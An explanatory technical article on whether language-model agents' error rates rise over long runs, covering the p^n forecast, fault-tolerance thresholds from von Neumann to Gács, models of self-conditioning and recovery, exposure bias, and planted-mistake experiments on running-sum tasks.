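# Do language-model agents make more errors as a run goes on? State-dependent and rising per-step error rates

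## What fault-tolerance arguments assume about each step

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a large language model, a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model writes an action, such as a search query, an edit to a file or a move in a game. Ordinary software executes the action and adds the result to the model's context, the text that the model reads before it writes again. The cycle repeats until the agent finishes or gives up. A step is one unit of this work whose correctness someone can judge, such as a tool call, a move or an update of a running total. A trajectory, or run, is the sequence of steps in one attempt, together with what the agent observed.

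Some tasks take hundreds of steps or more, so even a small chance of error at each step matters. The standard pessimistic forecast for long runs and the classical proof that redundancy can make them reliable rest on different assumptions about that chance.

### The p^n forecast

If each step is right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the run, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. At p = 0.99, the chance of success drops below one half at 69 steps, to 37% at 100 steps, and to about one in 23,000 at 1,000 steps. To finish a 1,000-step task at least half the time, an agent needs an error rate of about 0.07% per step or lower.

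In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this formula to argue against the basic design of current language models. These models are autoregressive, meaning that each token they produce becomes part of the input for the next. According to *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of notes on a keynote LeCun gave that year, LeCun argued that if each token is wrong with probability e, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n, so answers diverge exponentially from the correct one as they lengthen. In posts reproduced on a Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun defined e as the chance that a token leaves the tree of correct answers, and added that training can reduce e but cannot eliminate the problem. In September 2025 LeCun still told a New York University seminar that such models "are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU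 seminar*.

The algebra is correct, but its assumptions are disputed. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the per-step error rate e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and nothing repairs an error once it has happened. LeCun granted in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. The formula requires less than independence. If each step has the same chance p of being right, given that every earlier step was right, then the chance that all n steps are right is p^n, whatever happens after a mistake.

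The argument depends mostly on the assumption that an answer can't recover from a mistake. With a per-token error rate e of 1%, the formula puts the chance that an answer is still correct at one half after about 70 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. Miranda's alternative model has two states, on track and off track, and an answer that has gone off track has some chance of getting back at each step. A proof checker creates that chance by rejecting a bad line and letting the language model try again.

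### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Early computer designers faced similar arithmetic with hardware. Pippenger (1986) points out in *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise* that a network of L components, each failing with probability at most ε, fails with probability at most Lε. Once L passes 1/ε, this bound exceeds 1 and is useless. Von Neumann (1952) showed in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* that a machine of any size can still work reliably without better parts.

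Without correction, a one-bit memory that copies itself every cycle, and miscopies with probability ε, is right after s cycles with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^s. At ε = 0.01, that is 62% after 69 cycles. This is higher than p^n because a second error reverses the first, but the probability still falls towards one half, where the memory holds no information about the original bit.

Von Neumann's remedy was to run three copies and take the majority. Let e be the chance that any one copy's output is wrong, and suppose that the copies err independently. Two or three of them are wrong together with probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³, which equals 3e² − 2e³. The voter is a faulty part too, and inverts its output with probability ε. The result is therefore wrong if the majority is wrong and the voter works, or if the majority is right and the voter fails:

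e' = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3e² − 2e³)

Three such results can feed another voter, and so on. If ε = 0.01 and the copies start out wrong 20% of the time, successive rounds bring the error to 11.2%, 4.4%, 1.6% and 1.1%, and it settles near 1.03%. This is just above the last voter's own failure rate of 1%, and no arrangement of this kind can bring the error below that rate.

Majority voting can recover from errors only when ε, the probability that a vote itself goes wrong, is below 1/6. When e, the error rate of the inputs, is close to one half, a round of voting multiplies its distance from one half by 1.5(1 − 2ε), which exceeds 1 only if ε < 1/6. If ε is 1/6 or more, each round moves the error rate closer to one half, until the output is no better than a coin toss.

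Reliable computation is harder than reliable storage, because the correct inputs to a gate may differ from each other, and then one wrong input can make the output wrong. Von Neumann alternated computing gates with voting gates. His rigorous version needed ε below 0.0073 and roughly tripled the number of parts for each extra layer of depth, which he called impractical. A second design carries every signal on a bundle of wires. Its overhead factor grows only with the logarithm of the circuit's size, as Tan, Ho and Chuang (2024) recount in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*.

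Pippenger and McCann (2007), in *Fault Tolerance in Cellular Automata at High Fault Rates*, state the general result that for every final error probability a user will tolerate, there is a component failure rate low enough to achieve it, and that this rate does not depend on the size of the computation. The threshold is the component error rate below which redundancy can keep a computation of any length reliable. Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, stress that fault tolerance, unlike ordinary error correction, does not rely on perfect gates to do the correcting. Redundancy is attractive for agents, and some systems already apply it by voting on language-model steps.

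### Constant, independent and bounded

An error rate is constant if it is the same at every step, independent if earlier errors do not change it, and bounded if it stays below one fixed number whatever the history of the run. Simple hypothetical agents show that these properties are distinct, although people often treat them as one.

Suppose an agent errs at step t with probability t/1,000, regardless of its earlier errors. Its errors are independent, but by step 200 its error rate is 20%, and majority voting among three copies can no longer help. A second agent misreads its instructions in 1% of runs and then gets every step wrong. Averaged over runs, its error rate is 1% at every step, but after one error the next is certain, so its errors are neither independent nor usefully bounded. A third agent errs on 0.2% of steps before its first mistake and on 0.9% afterward. Its error rate is not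 constant and its errors are not independent, but the rate never exceeds 1%, so a proof that tolerates a 1% error rate at each step still covers it.

Fault-tolerance arguments need some limit on how often copies fail together. Without one, von Neumann's bound on the error rate of a vote is ε + 3e, where ε is the error rate of the voting step itself and e is that of a single copy. This bound is higher than e, so each layer of voting can add to the error. For example, if three copies of the agent that misreads its instructions share the misreading, all three are wrong together in 1% of cases, and the vote returns their wrong answer.

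A condition weaker than full independence also rules this out. In *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, Gács (1986) studied rows of simple identical cells that update based on their neighbours' states. He required only that, for any given m places, the probability that all of them fail is at most ε^m. Independent failures at rate ε satisfy this condition, as do many patterns of dependent failures.

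The reason it suffices is that one can simply count. A voter's output is wrong only if the voter failed or at least two of its three inputs were wrong. There are three pairs of inputs. If each input comes from separate parts, the ε^m condition lets the bounds for the two members of a pair multiply, so both are wrong with probability at most e². This gives

e' ≤ ε + 3e²

with no appeal to independence. At ε = 0.01 this bound also settles near 0.0103. The cost appears only at the limit, since the cruder count works up to ε = 1/12, where the exact calculation reached 1/6.

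If each step errs with probability at most ε, regardless of which earlier steps failed, then the probability that m given steps all err is at most ε^m, because the conditional probabilities multiply. Pippenger assumed such a bound for circuits, where each gate works with probability at least ρ even given that other gates have failed. He proved that when ρ is about 0.984, reliable computation is possible in roughly twice the time.

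*Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* (Gács, 2008) likewise requires that, given any past, the probability that k chosen cells all fail at the next moment is at most ε^k. Gács compares the source of the faults to an adversary who may do anything this inequality allows. Pippenger and McCann use a similar model, which they trace to von Neumann. In it, faults occur independently at rate ε, and then an opponent who can see all of them decides which become actual failures.

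The ε^m condition is a little looser than the step-by-step bound. It allows a second failure to be certain after a first, as long as the first has a probability below ε². But if every step after a mistake fails, the condition no longer holds once m is large enough, however rare that mistake is.

Assuming a constant error rate makes it possible to prove that a higher rate is tolerable. Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, studied formulas, which are circuits where each gate feeds only one other. They proved that the limit for three-input gates is exactly 1/6 if every gate fails at a constant and precisely known rate. If the rate is only an upper bound on how often each gate fails, they could place the limit only between 0.08415 and 1/6. In both cases the limit is above zero, and below it a formula can be reliable however long it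 is.

Quantum computing has a similar result, though its components are far more delicate. In *Quantum accuracy threshold for concatenated distance-3 codes*, Aliferis, Gottesman and Preskill gave a threshold proof that extends to faults correlated in space and time. They use the same kind of count. A protected gate fails only if at least two faults occur in and around it, so they count the pairs of faults that could make it fail.

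The hardware proofs require a machine to perform many actions at once, and this requirement transfers poorly to agents. Pippenger and McCann argue that a machine performing one action at a time cannot keep up with faults, because its stored data decay while it works elsewhere. An agent's files and transcript are stored on dependable disks, so the text does not change between steps. Errors enter when the model reads the text and writes more.

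### Three rates from the same runs

Pippenger and McCann distinguish a failure, where a part does not do its job, from an error, where a value differs from what it should have been. An agent that adds correctly to a wrong running total produces another error but no new failure. The ε^m condition limits failures, so counting wrong totals can make an agent seem to violate the condition when it doesn't.

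Even when people agree on which steps are wrong, the same records yield different error rates depending on which runs are counted. The per-step error rate is the share of steps at a given position that are wrong, over all runs, including those that already contain an error. The first-error hazard is the chance that a run with no error so far makes its first error at the next step. A conditional error rate is the chance of an error at the next step given a particular history. In the invented example below, that history is at least one earlier mistake.

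| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | right | right | right | right |
| Run B | right | right | right | right |
| Run C | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Run D | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| Per-step error rate | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| First-error hazard | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0/2 | 0/2 |
| Conditional error rate after an earlier mistake | none yet | 0/1 | 2/2 | 2/2 |

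The per-step error rate doubles from the first half to the second, but the hazard falls to zero because the two runs that were still error-free after the first half stayed that way. Someone who saw only the error rate would conclude that the agent gets worse as it goes on, while someone who saw only the hazard would conclude the opposite.

The p^n forecast uses the hazard, which is the chance of an error at a step given that the run has been clean so far. Multiplying the chances of staying clean gives 3/4 × 2/3 × 1 × 1 = 1/2, which matches the two clean runs out of four. The redundancy proofs require a bound on the error rate after every possible history, including those that contain errors. An agent with a low average error rate per step can still violate that bound if its error rate is high only after histories too rare to noticeably affect the average.

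The conditional rate doesn't show whether early mistakes in runs C and D caused the later ones or whether those runs simply had harder tasks. The difference hardly affects the reliability of a vote, since copies working on the same hard task tend to go wrong together anyway. But it matters a great deal when choosing a remedy, because removing an agent's mistakes from its context does not make the task easier.

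### How the bound could fail for agents

Von Neumann assumed that each component fails with a constant probability ε, independent of time and all previous inputs, but he called this assumption unrealistic. He noted that failure probabilities may change with previous history, or simply with time, and left that case unsolved. Both concerns apply to language-model agents.

An agent reads its own earlier output, including its mistakes, so one error can affect later steps. Von Neumann described a small memory circuit that fires on alternate beats. If it misses one, it keeps the wrong rhythm until another mistake happens to reset it, so the machine, in his words, "remembers its mistakes". The wrong value persists, but the part's failure rate stays the same. A language model's error rate could itself rise if earlier errors in its context made new ones more likely, a tendency researchers call self-conditioning.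 A rate that rises once and then levels off may still be below the fault-tolerance threshold, but a rate that keeps rising with each mistake may not stay there.

Each step also adds text to the context, even when nothing has gone wrong. If a model's accuracy falls as its input lengthens (context degradation), the first-error hazard rises during the run, as it does for the earlier agent with error rate t/1,000. Extra copies would not help for long, because every copy that reads the same long context also loses accuracy.

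The hardware proofs usually assume that a fault doesn't change the rule a component follows. Gács requires faults to be transient, meaning that a fault may corrupt a cell's state but not its rule of operation, so the cell behaves properly at the next moment unless a new fault strikes. Drift, a gradual change in an agent's goals, habits or beliefs over a long run, can violate this assumption, because an agent that has come to pursue a slightly different task has in effect changed its rule.

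Some designs can tolerate permanent faults. Pippenger and McCann report that a two-dimensional grid in which each cell takes the majority of itself and two neighbours preserves a bit through transient faults if they are rare enough. It cannot preserve the bit through a mixture that includes permanent faults, however rare, but a simple three-dimensional version of the grid can.

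## The mathematics of errors that depend on earlier errors

When an agent's mistakes make further mistakes more likely, its error rate can level off or keep rising for as long as it runs. The outcome depends on how long a mistake affects later steps and how easily the agent recovers. A few small models show this, using numbers invented for illustration except where they come from a named work.

### When only the previous step matters

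Suppose an agent errs with probability a after a correct step and b after a wrong one, and nothing earlier makes any difference. Mathematicians call this a two-state chain. If the agent's per-step error rate is e at one step, the rate at the next step is

e' = a(1 − e) + be

Take a = 0.02 and b = 0.30. If the agent begins as it would after a correct step, its error rate over the first four steps is 2%, 2.56%, 2.72% and 2.76%. It levels off where e' equals e, which happens at

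e = a/(a + 1 − b)

or 2.8%. A mistake makes an error at the next step 15 times as likely, yet the overall rate rises by less than one percentage point. The step after a mistake is still right 70% of the time, and a single right step returns the agent to 2%.

In a run with no errors so far, the chance of an error at the next step stays at 2%, so 13% of runs have no errors after 100 steps. Independent errors at the chain's long-run rate of 2.8% would leave only 6% of runs without one. The chain's errors cluster, so more runs have none.

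The same bursts cause trouble for redundancy proofs, which require that the probability of m given steps all failing is at most ε^m. Once the chain has settled, m consecutive steps are all wrong with probability eb^(m−1). For the condition to hold, ε must be at least the m-th root of that number:

| Consecutive wrong steps (m) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ε that satisfies the condition | 0.028 | 0.091 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.293 |

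As m grows, ε rises towards b = 0.30. The counting argument for majority votes works only for ε up to 1/12, and the exact calculation for independent faults works only up to 1/6. An agent that errs on fewer than 3% of its steps can therefore fall outside both guarantees.

Correcting mistakes between steps can bring the error rate after a mistake back below the limit of 1/12. Suppose the agent errs at rate a after a correct step and rate b after a mistake, and a check catches a share c of wrong steps, which the system replaces before the model reads them. The error rate after a mistake is then ca + (1 − c)b. With a = 2% and b = 30%, a check with c = 0.9 lowers that rate from 30% to 4.8%, and any c above about 0.77 brings it below 1/12. This assumes that the check is equally likely to catch each mistake, whatever it missed before. A check that always misses one kind of mistake won't stop bursts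 of that kind. Correction also doesn't lower the rate if the agent errs after a mistake only because it has reached a hard part of the task.

Voting on each step is a weaker remedy for bursts. Suppose three copies read the same agreed history and err independently given that history, and the vote itself adds no errors. Voting then lowers the long-run error rate from 2.8% to 0.15%, but the majority is still wrong 21.6% of the time after a wrong step, compared with 0.12% after a correct one.

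### When the whole history matters

A language model's context can hold every mistake since the start of a run. A simple way to represent this is to let the error rate depend on x, the share of all steps so far that were wrong:

f(x) = ε + βx

Here ε is the error rate with a clean history, and β is the strength of self-conditioning. x tends to rise when f(x) is greater than x, because new steps are then wrong more often than old ones were, and to fall when f(x) is smaller. The share settles where f(x) = x, at x = ε/(1 − β), which is below 1 as long as ε + β is below 1.

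With ε = 0.02, the average error rate over many runs develops as follows:

| β | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4% |
| 0.90 | 9.4% | 11.6% | 15.8% | 20% |
| 0.98 | 11.7% | 15.7% | 26.5% | 100% |

As β nears 1, the final error rate rises steeply and the approach to it becomes extremely slow. The gap between the current rate and the final one shrinks in proportion to n^−(1−β), where n is the number of steps taken. Halving that gap takes four times as many steps when β is 0.5, but about 1,000 times as many when β is 0.9. After 1,000 steps, the error rate of an agent that will level off at 20% differs by only four percentage points from that of an agent approaching 100%, so a rising curve is weak evidence of whether the error rate has a limit below 100%.

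Early mistakes also have a large effect in this model. With β = 0.9, the expected share of wrong steps among the first 1,000 is 10% if the first step is right and 62% if it is wrong. The gap is partly an artefact, because after a wrong first step the history consists entirely of errors. If only the last 50 steps counted, an early mistake would stop mattering much sooner, and how quickly the error rate settles would depend on those 50 steps instead of the length of the whole run.

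A low final error rate is not enough to satisfy the redundancy proofs. With β = 0.5 the agent's error rate settles at 4%, but after a history of only errors it is ε + β, or 52%. A run starts with m errors in a row with probability 0.02 × 0.52^(m−1), so by the same argument as before, the ε in the proofs must be raised to 0.52.

The function f need not be a straight line. Suppose the error rate starts at 2%, rises by three percentage points for every percentage point of x, and stops rising at 10%. Despite the steep initial rise, the agent settles at a high error rate of 10% and never exceeds it, whatever its history.

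A curve with a sudden jump is more dangerous. If the error rate is 2% while fewer than a tenth of past steps are wrong, and 60% otherwise, a run can settle at either 2% or 60%, depending largely on luck in the early steps. The average over all runs falls between these two rates, so it is not a rate at which any run settles.

### Contamination and recovery

In the models so far, a mistake affects only the chance of further mistakes. On a real task it may also do lasting damage, such as deleting a file that the agent needs later. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe this with three states. A run is clean, contaminated by an error that it could still put right, or irreversibly failed. At each step:

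- a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q
- a contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r
- a contaminated run fails for good with probability d

With q = 0.03 and d = 0.05, Wang and colleagues calculate that raising r from 0 to 0.25 lifts the share of runs that have not failed after 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6 (more exactly, from 11% to 64%). The p^n forecast is the same for the agents with r = 0 and r = 0.25, because each has a 3% chance of a first error at each step and so completes 100 steps without any error in 4.8% of runs.

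Recovery has this much effect because it makes a contaminated run less likely to fail. Given enough steps, a contaminated run fails before it recovers with probability d/(r + d), which is 1 when r is 0 and 1/6 when r is 0.25. Without recovery, q would have to fall from 3% to below 0.6% to reach 64% survival.

Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival in this model depends mainly on r. This holds for an agent that rarely notices its mistakes, because increases in r help a lot when r is low. Once recovery is common, the chance of failure per step is roughly qd/(r + d), and halving q helps about as much as doubling r. As long as d is above zero, recovery can only delay failure, not prevent it. At r = 0.25, only about 1% of runs survive 1,000 steps.

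A record of only the final failures can also make an agent seem to be deteriorating when q, r and d are constant. With r = 0, no run can fail on its first step, because it has to become contaminated first. The chance that a surviving run fails is 0.15% at the second step, about 2.8% after 100 steps, and eventually 3%. It rises because a growing share of the surviving runs is carrying an error.

### Mistakes that grow with the square of the length

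Researchers in imitation learning encountered a similar problem before language models existed. Imitation learning trains a program on examples of what an expert did in different situations. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats each example as a separate prediction problem. A program that learns to drive this way trains mostly on views from the middle of the road. If it drifts to the edge, it has few examples to go by, so it may steer badly and drift further.

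Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the number of mistakes a learner makes when imitating an expert can grow with the square of the task's length. If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps when its own actions determine the situations it faces.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* gives a short argument for this, in which a learner gets lost after its first error. If that error comes at step t, every step from t to the end counts as wrong, which is T − t + 1 steps. With an error chance of ε at each step, the expected number of wrong steps is at most ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or about εT²/2. At ε = 0.001, the expected number is 4.9 for T = 100 and 18.8 for T = 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples it. The growth must eventually slow,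 because a run of T steps cannot contain more than T mistakes.

The worst case is the two-state chain with b = 1, in which the learner makes an error at every step after its first mistake. The ε in the theorem is measured only in situations the expert encounters, so it determines a, the error rate after a correct step, but not b, the error rate after an error. With b = 0.30, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to T.

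Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, report that the quadratic bound is tight, meaning that some problems really do produce such growth. They cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts the next item of a sequence from the previous one. It errs with probability ε when given the correct previous item, but when it runs on its own output the expected number of mistakes is

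T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the expected number of mistakes is 28.7, compared with one if someone supplied the correct item each time. The formula also describes the one-bit memory that copies itself every cycle, where copying rarely fails but errors accumulate.

Ross and colleagues also prove when the extra cost grows only linearly with T. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most uTε. If the expert could get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant, but if a single mistake can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again.

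Training can aim for a low error rate in the situations the learner itself gets into. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the method Ross and colleagues propose, lets the learner act, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation that came up, adds the answers to the training data, and trains again. It outperformed earlier methods on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros. However, DAgger can't change u. For example, training a driver on more views from the edge of the road doesn't help once the car has gone over a cliff.

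Researchers are still studying why errors compound. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) distinguishes two possible causes. The learner may have seen too few examples, in which case more demonstrations would help, or it may be unable to represent what the expert does no matter how many it sees.

### Exposure bias in language models

Developers first train a language model to predict each token of existing text from the tokens before it. This is called teacher forcing, because the preceding tokens always come from the real text, even where the model would have written something different. When the model generates text, it continues its own output instead. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) defines exposure bias as this mismatch between training and generation.

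Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, showed that teacher forcing is a form of behaviour cloning, with the writers of the training text as the expert. The bounds for behaviour cloning therefore apply to language models trained this way, and a model's total error over T tokens lies between Tε and T²ε. Error here means how far the model's next-token probabilities are from those of an ideal model, so a model can make errors without its output being false.

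Arora and colleagues tested where language models fall in this range by giving a small version of GPT-2 (2019) the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and letting it continue up to a length of 512 tokens. They used a copy of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia text as a stand-in for the ideal model. Accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length. Compared with the minimum of Tε, the model made 39% more errors when it sampled tokens at random, 61% more when it always took the likeliest token, and 70% more under beam search, which tracks several candidate texts at once.

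Those percentages are small compared with the worst case. The quadratic bound would allow total error to reach about 500 times the minimum at this length, but the measured total was at most about 1.7 times the minimum. GPT-2 could evidently recover after its first unusual token. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) reached a more sceptical conclusion, finding that a model lost some quality when it continued from its own text, but that the loss was limited and did not grow as the text got longer. It attributed this to language models' ability to recover from a distorted beginning. Both studies measured the quality of ordinary prose, where a clumsy sentence seldom makes the next one wrong. An agent that has recorded a wrong account balance may be more likely to get later steps wrong as a result.

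*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) applies the quadratic bound to distillation, in which a small language model learns from the written reasoning of a larger one. It states that the divergence between whole sequences can grow as L²ε over L steps, where ε is the chance that the student departs from the teacher at each step. This quadratic growth applies to the number of steps the student spends off the teacher's path. The probability that the student departs at all is at most Lε, the sum of the per-step chances.

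The usual remedy is to train a model on its own output, as in DAgger. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* does this for a search system that looks up documents in several rounds, where a wrong passage stays in the query for every later round. The remedy requires a teacher that can choose the right next step after a mistake, and *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) points out that a language-model teacher may not be able to. The teacher's guidance becomes less reliable as the student's history strays further from anything the teacher would have written. An agent trained on its own runs should have a smaller gap between a and b than one trained only on correct examples, but the theory does not predict how much smaller.

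### Why step rates do not multiply into a run rate

Per-step error rates, even when known exactly, do not determine how often whole runs succeed. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* with a fair coin. Suppose an agent takes two steps, and one coin flip decides both: they are right on heads and wrong on tails. Each step is right half the time, so multiplying the steps' success rates predicts that the run succeeds a quarter of the time, but it succeeds half the time. Now suppose the first step is right only on heads and the second only on tails. The step rates and their product are unchanged, but the run never succeeds because one step is always wrong.

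For two steps that are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are right is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between them. If errors tend to occur together, ρ is positive and the product p₁p₂ is too pessimistic. The two-state chain showed the same effect when 13% of its runs stayed clean instead of the predicted 6%.

The right factor at each step is one minus the first-error hazard, the chance that a clean run stays clean. Lin and colleagues derive how far this conditional chance can differ from the ordinary per-step rate. Let R be the share of runs that are still clean, p the share of all runs that get the next step right, and ρ the correlation between getting it right and having been clean so far. The difference is

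ρ√(p(1 − p)) √((1 − R)/R)

The last factor grows as clean runs become rare. If only 5% of runs are still clean before a step that 99% of runs get right, a correlation of just 0.02 means that clean runs err on that step 0.13% of the time, compared with 1% for all runs. Late in a long task, we may therefore learn very little about the hazard from the per-step error rate.

Lin and colleagues found such a correlation in ALFWorld, a text-based game in which an agent carries out household tasks. It was positive for both models they tested, and after the first few steps, more runs were still free of errors than the product of the per-step success rates predicted. When the models answered chains of questions, a positive correlation could be distinguished from zero in only one of four conditions, and only barely.

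The result also depends on what counts as a correct step. If a step counts as correct whenever the run can still succeed after it, the first step in the second coin example is always incorrect, since failure is certain either way, and the contradiction disappears. But to apply this definition, someone watching the run would need to know whether success was still possible, which is what they are trying to estimate.

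Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, extends the p^n forecast to hazards that vary during a run. If the hazard is at least α at every step, whatever the error-free history so far, then the chance of M correct claims in a row is at most (1 − α)^M. Pakniyat notes that a later correction does not make the earlier history error-free, so the bound limits the chance of a perfect run, not the chance of a correct final answer. Without a minimum hazard, the hazard could keep falling during a run, and perfect runs could be much more common than any fixed α suggests. Pakniyat leaves measuring α for actual models to future work.

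### Few runs stay clean long enough to measure

The hazard late in a run is hard to measure because few runs are still error-free by then. Suppose 1,000 runs each have a constant 1% chance of a first error at every step. After 300 steps, about 49 of them are still error-free. The expected number of errors among those 49 at the next step is about 0.5, and 61% of such experiments will have none. Zero errors in 49 attempts is compatible with any hazard up to about 6%, so this experiment could miss a hazard that had risen to several times its original level.

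According to Lin and colleagues, the standard error of the estimated hazard is proportional to 1/√(NR), where N is the number of runs and R is the share that are still error-free. Measuring the hazard as precisely after 300 steps as at the first step would take about 20 times as many runs.

Grouping neighbouring steps makes the estimate more precise. Between steps 251 and 300, the same 1,000 runs provide about 3,200 clean steps and 32 first errors, enough to estimate a hazard of 1% with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. That would be precise enough to detect a doubling, assuming the hazard hardly changes within those 50 steps. The first 50 steps provide about 39,500 clean steps and 395 first errors, so early steps dominate any figure pooled over the whole run. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately by length, along with the number of runs behind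 each.

When tasks differ in difficulty, the runs that still have no errors tend to be those with easy tasks, which lowers the measured hazard even if no agent has improved.

Error rates after several mistakes are also hard to measure, although redundancy proofs depend on them. In the two-state chain with a = 0.02 and b = 0.30, five wrong steps in a row begin at only about one position in 4,400. Waiting for such bursts to find out whether the next error rate is still 30% or has climbed to 60% would take a very large number of steps. An experimenter can use fewer steps by writing the history by hand. They can give a model a record of 300 correct steps, or replace a chosen share of them with wrong ones, and then measure only the step that follows.

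## Experiments that plant mistakes in a model's history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) wrote histories with planted mistakes for a simple addition task. They found self-conditioning in language models that answered without reasoning first. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

### A task that needs no planning

The model starts with a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the user supplies one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with only the new total. If the total is 57 and the next word is "doubt", worth −64, the right reply is −7. The dictionary provides all the knowledge the task requires and the user's words provide the plan, so Sinha and colleagues could attribute mistakes to poor execution.

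The experiments use two measures of accuracy. Task accuracy at a given turn is the share of runs with no mistakes up to that point. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the latest change to the total is right, even if the total was already wrong. Suppose the model writes 60 where the total should be 57, then subtracts 64 and replies −4. For turn accuracy, the first turn counts as wrong and the second as right. Turn accuracy is therefore one minus the per-step error rate.

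Sinha and colleagues ran models from two openly available families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3, 100 times each. The models had 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant hazard would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result. Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on, so a p^n forecast based on the first turn would have greatly overestimated the share of runs without a mistake.

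The models looked up numbers almost perfectly over long runs when that was their only task, and they added pairs of numbers equally well. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Sinha and colleagues counted replies that broke the format rules as wrong, so not every recorded mistake was arithmetical. Roughly a tenth of replies broke these rules, and Qwen3-8B broke them more often because it tried to write out the sum in the space for the answer.

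The "illusion" in the title is that small gains in per-step accuracy matter little. Under the p^n formula, which assumes a constant error rate per step, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the task a model can finish half the time from 69 steps to 693, even though the gain looks small on a test of single steps.

### Rewriting the history

In an ordinary run, the context grows as mistakes accumulate, so either could explain the fall in turn accuracy. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by replacing the model's earlier replies with totals written by a program, which made errors at a rate they set. They then measured turn accuracy at turn 100. The histories were equally long, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the mistakes.

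Giving the model a history without mistakes isolates context degradation from the effect of earlier errors. A corrected history is fairly realistic because the model replies only with totals, so the text is the same as a flawless run would have produced. Every run gets a corrected history, so the experiment also measures the first-error hazard at turn 100 (the chance of an error at that turn given none before it) across all runs, not only the few that would have reached that turn without a mistake.

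Given a history without mistakes, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, though the larger ones lost less accuracy. Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect, so greater size almost eliminated context degradation over 100 turns. But these three, like the smaller models, still showed self-conditioning, becoming less accurate as the share of wrong totals in the history rose.

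Sinha and colleagues describe one of their graphs as showing that self-conditioning increases with model size. Larger models start with higher accuracy on the clean history, so their accuracy can drop further, which may explain some of the increase.

The earlier model gives the error rate as f(x) = ε + βx, where x is the share of past steps that were wrong. The experiment measures f at turn 100 for several values of x. The error rate after a clean history is ε, and the slope is β if the curve is roughly straight. However, the error rate may also depend on how the mistakes are arranged. Ten mistakes in the last ten turns may do more harm than ten scattered ones, and a redundancy proof needs an upper limit on the error rate that holds in both cases.

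Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning follows from how developers train language models. A model learns to produce the likeliest continuation of a text, and after a series of wrong answers that may be another wrong answer. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains good examples, and larger models are better at imitating them. Sinha and colleagues relate their result to an earlier study, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), in which Muru Zhang and colleagues examined how one false statement from a model leads to others. The running-sum experiment added control over the number of earlier mistakes.

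### What removed the effect and what did not

Thinking models write out long reasoning before each answer, and developers train them with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. With thinking on, the Qwen3 models had about the same accuracy at turn 100 whatever the error rate in their history, even when every earlier total was wrong, so β was close to zero for this task. If that held at every turn and for every arrangement of mistakes, a limit on the error rate after a clean history would also apply after a faulty one.

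Deleting old turns also helped. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in Gemma3-12B's context, it stayed accurate for longer, and the fewer turns they kept, the better it did. They point out that this works because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns. An agent repairing a large program usually needs much more of its history.

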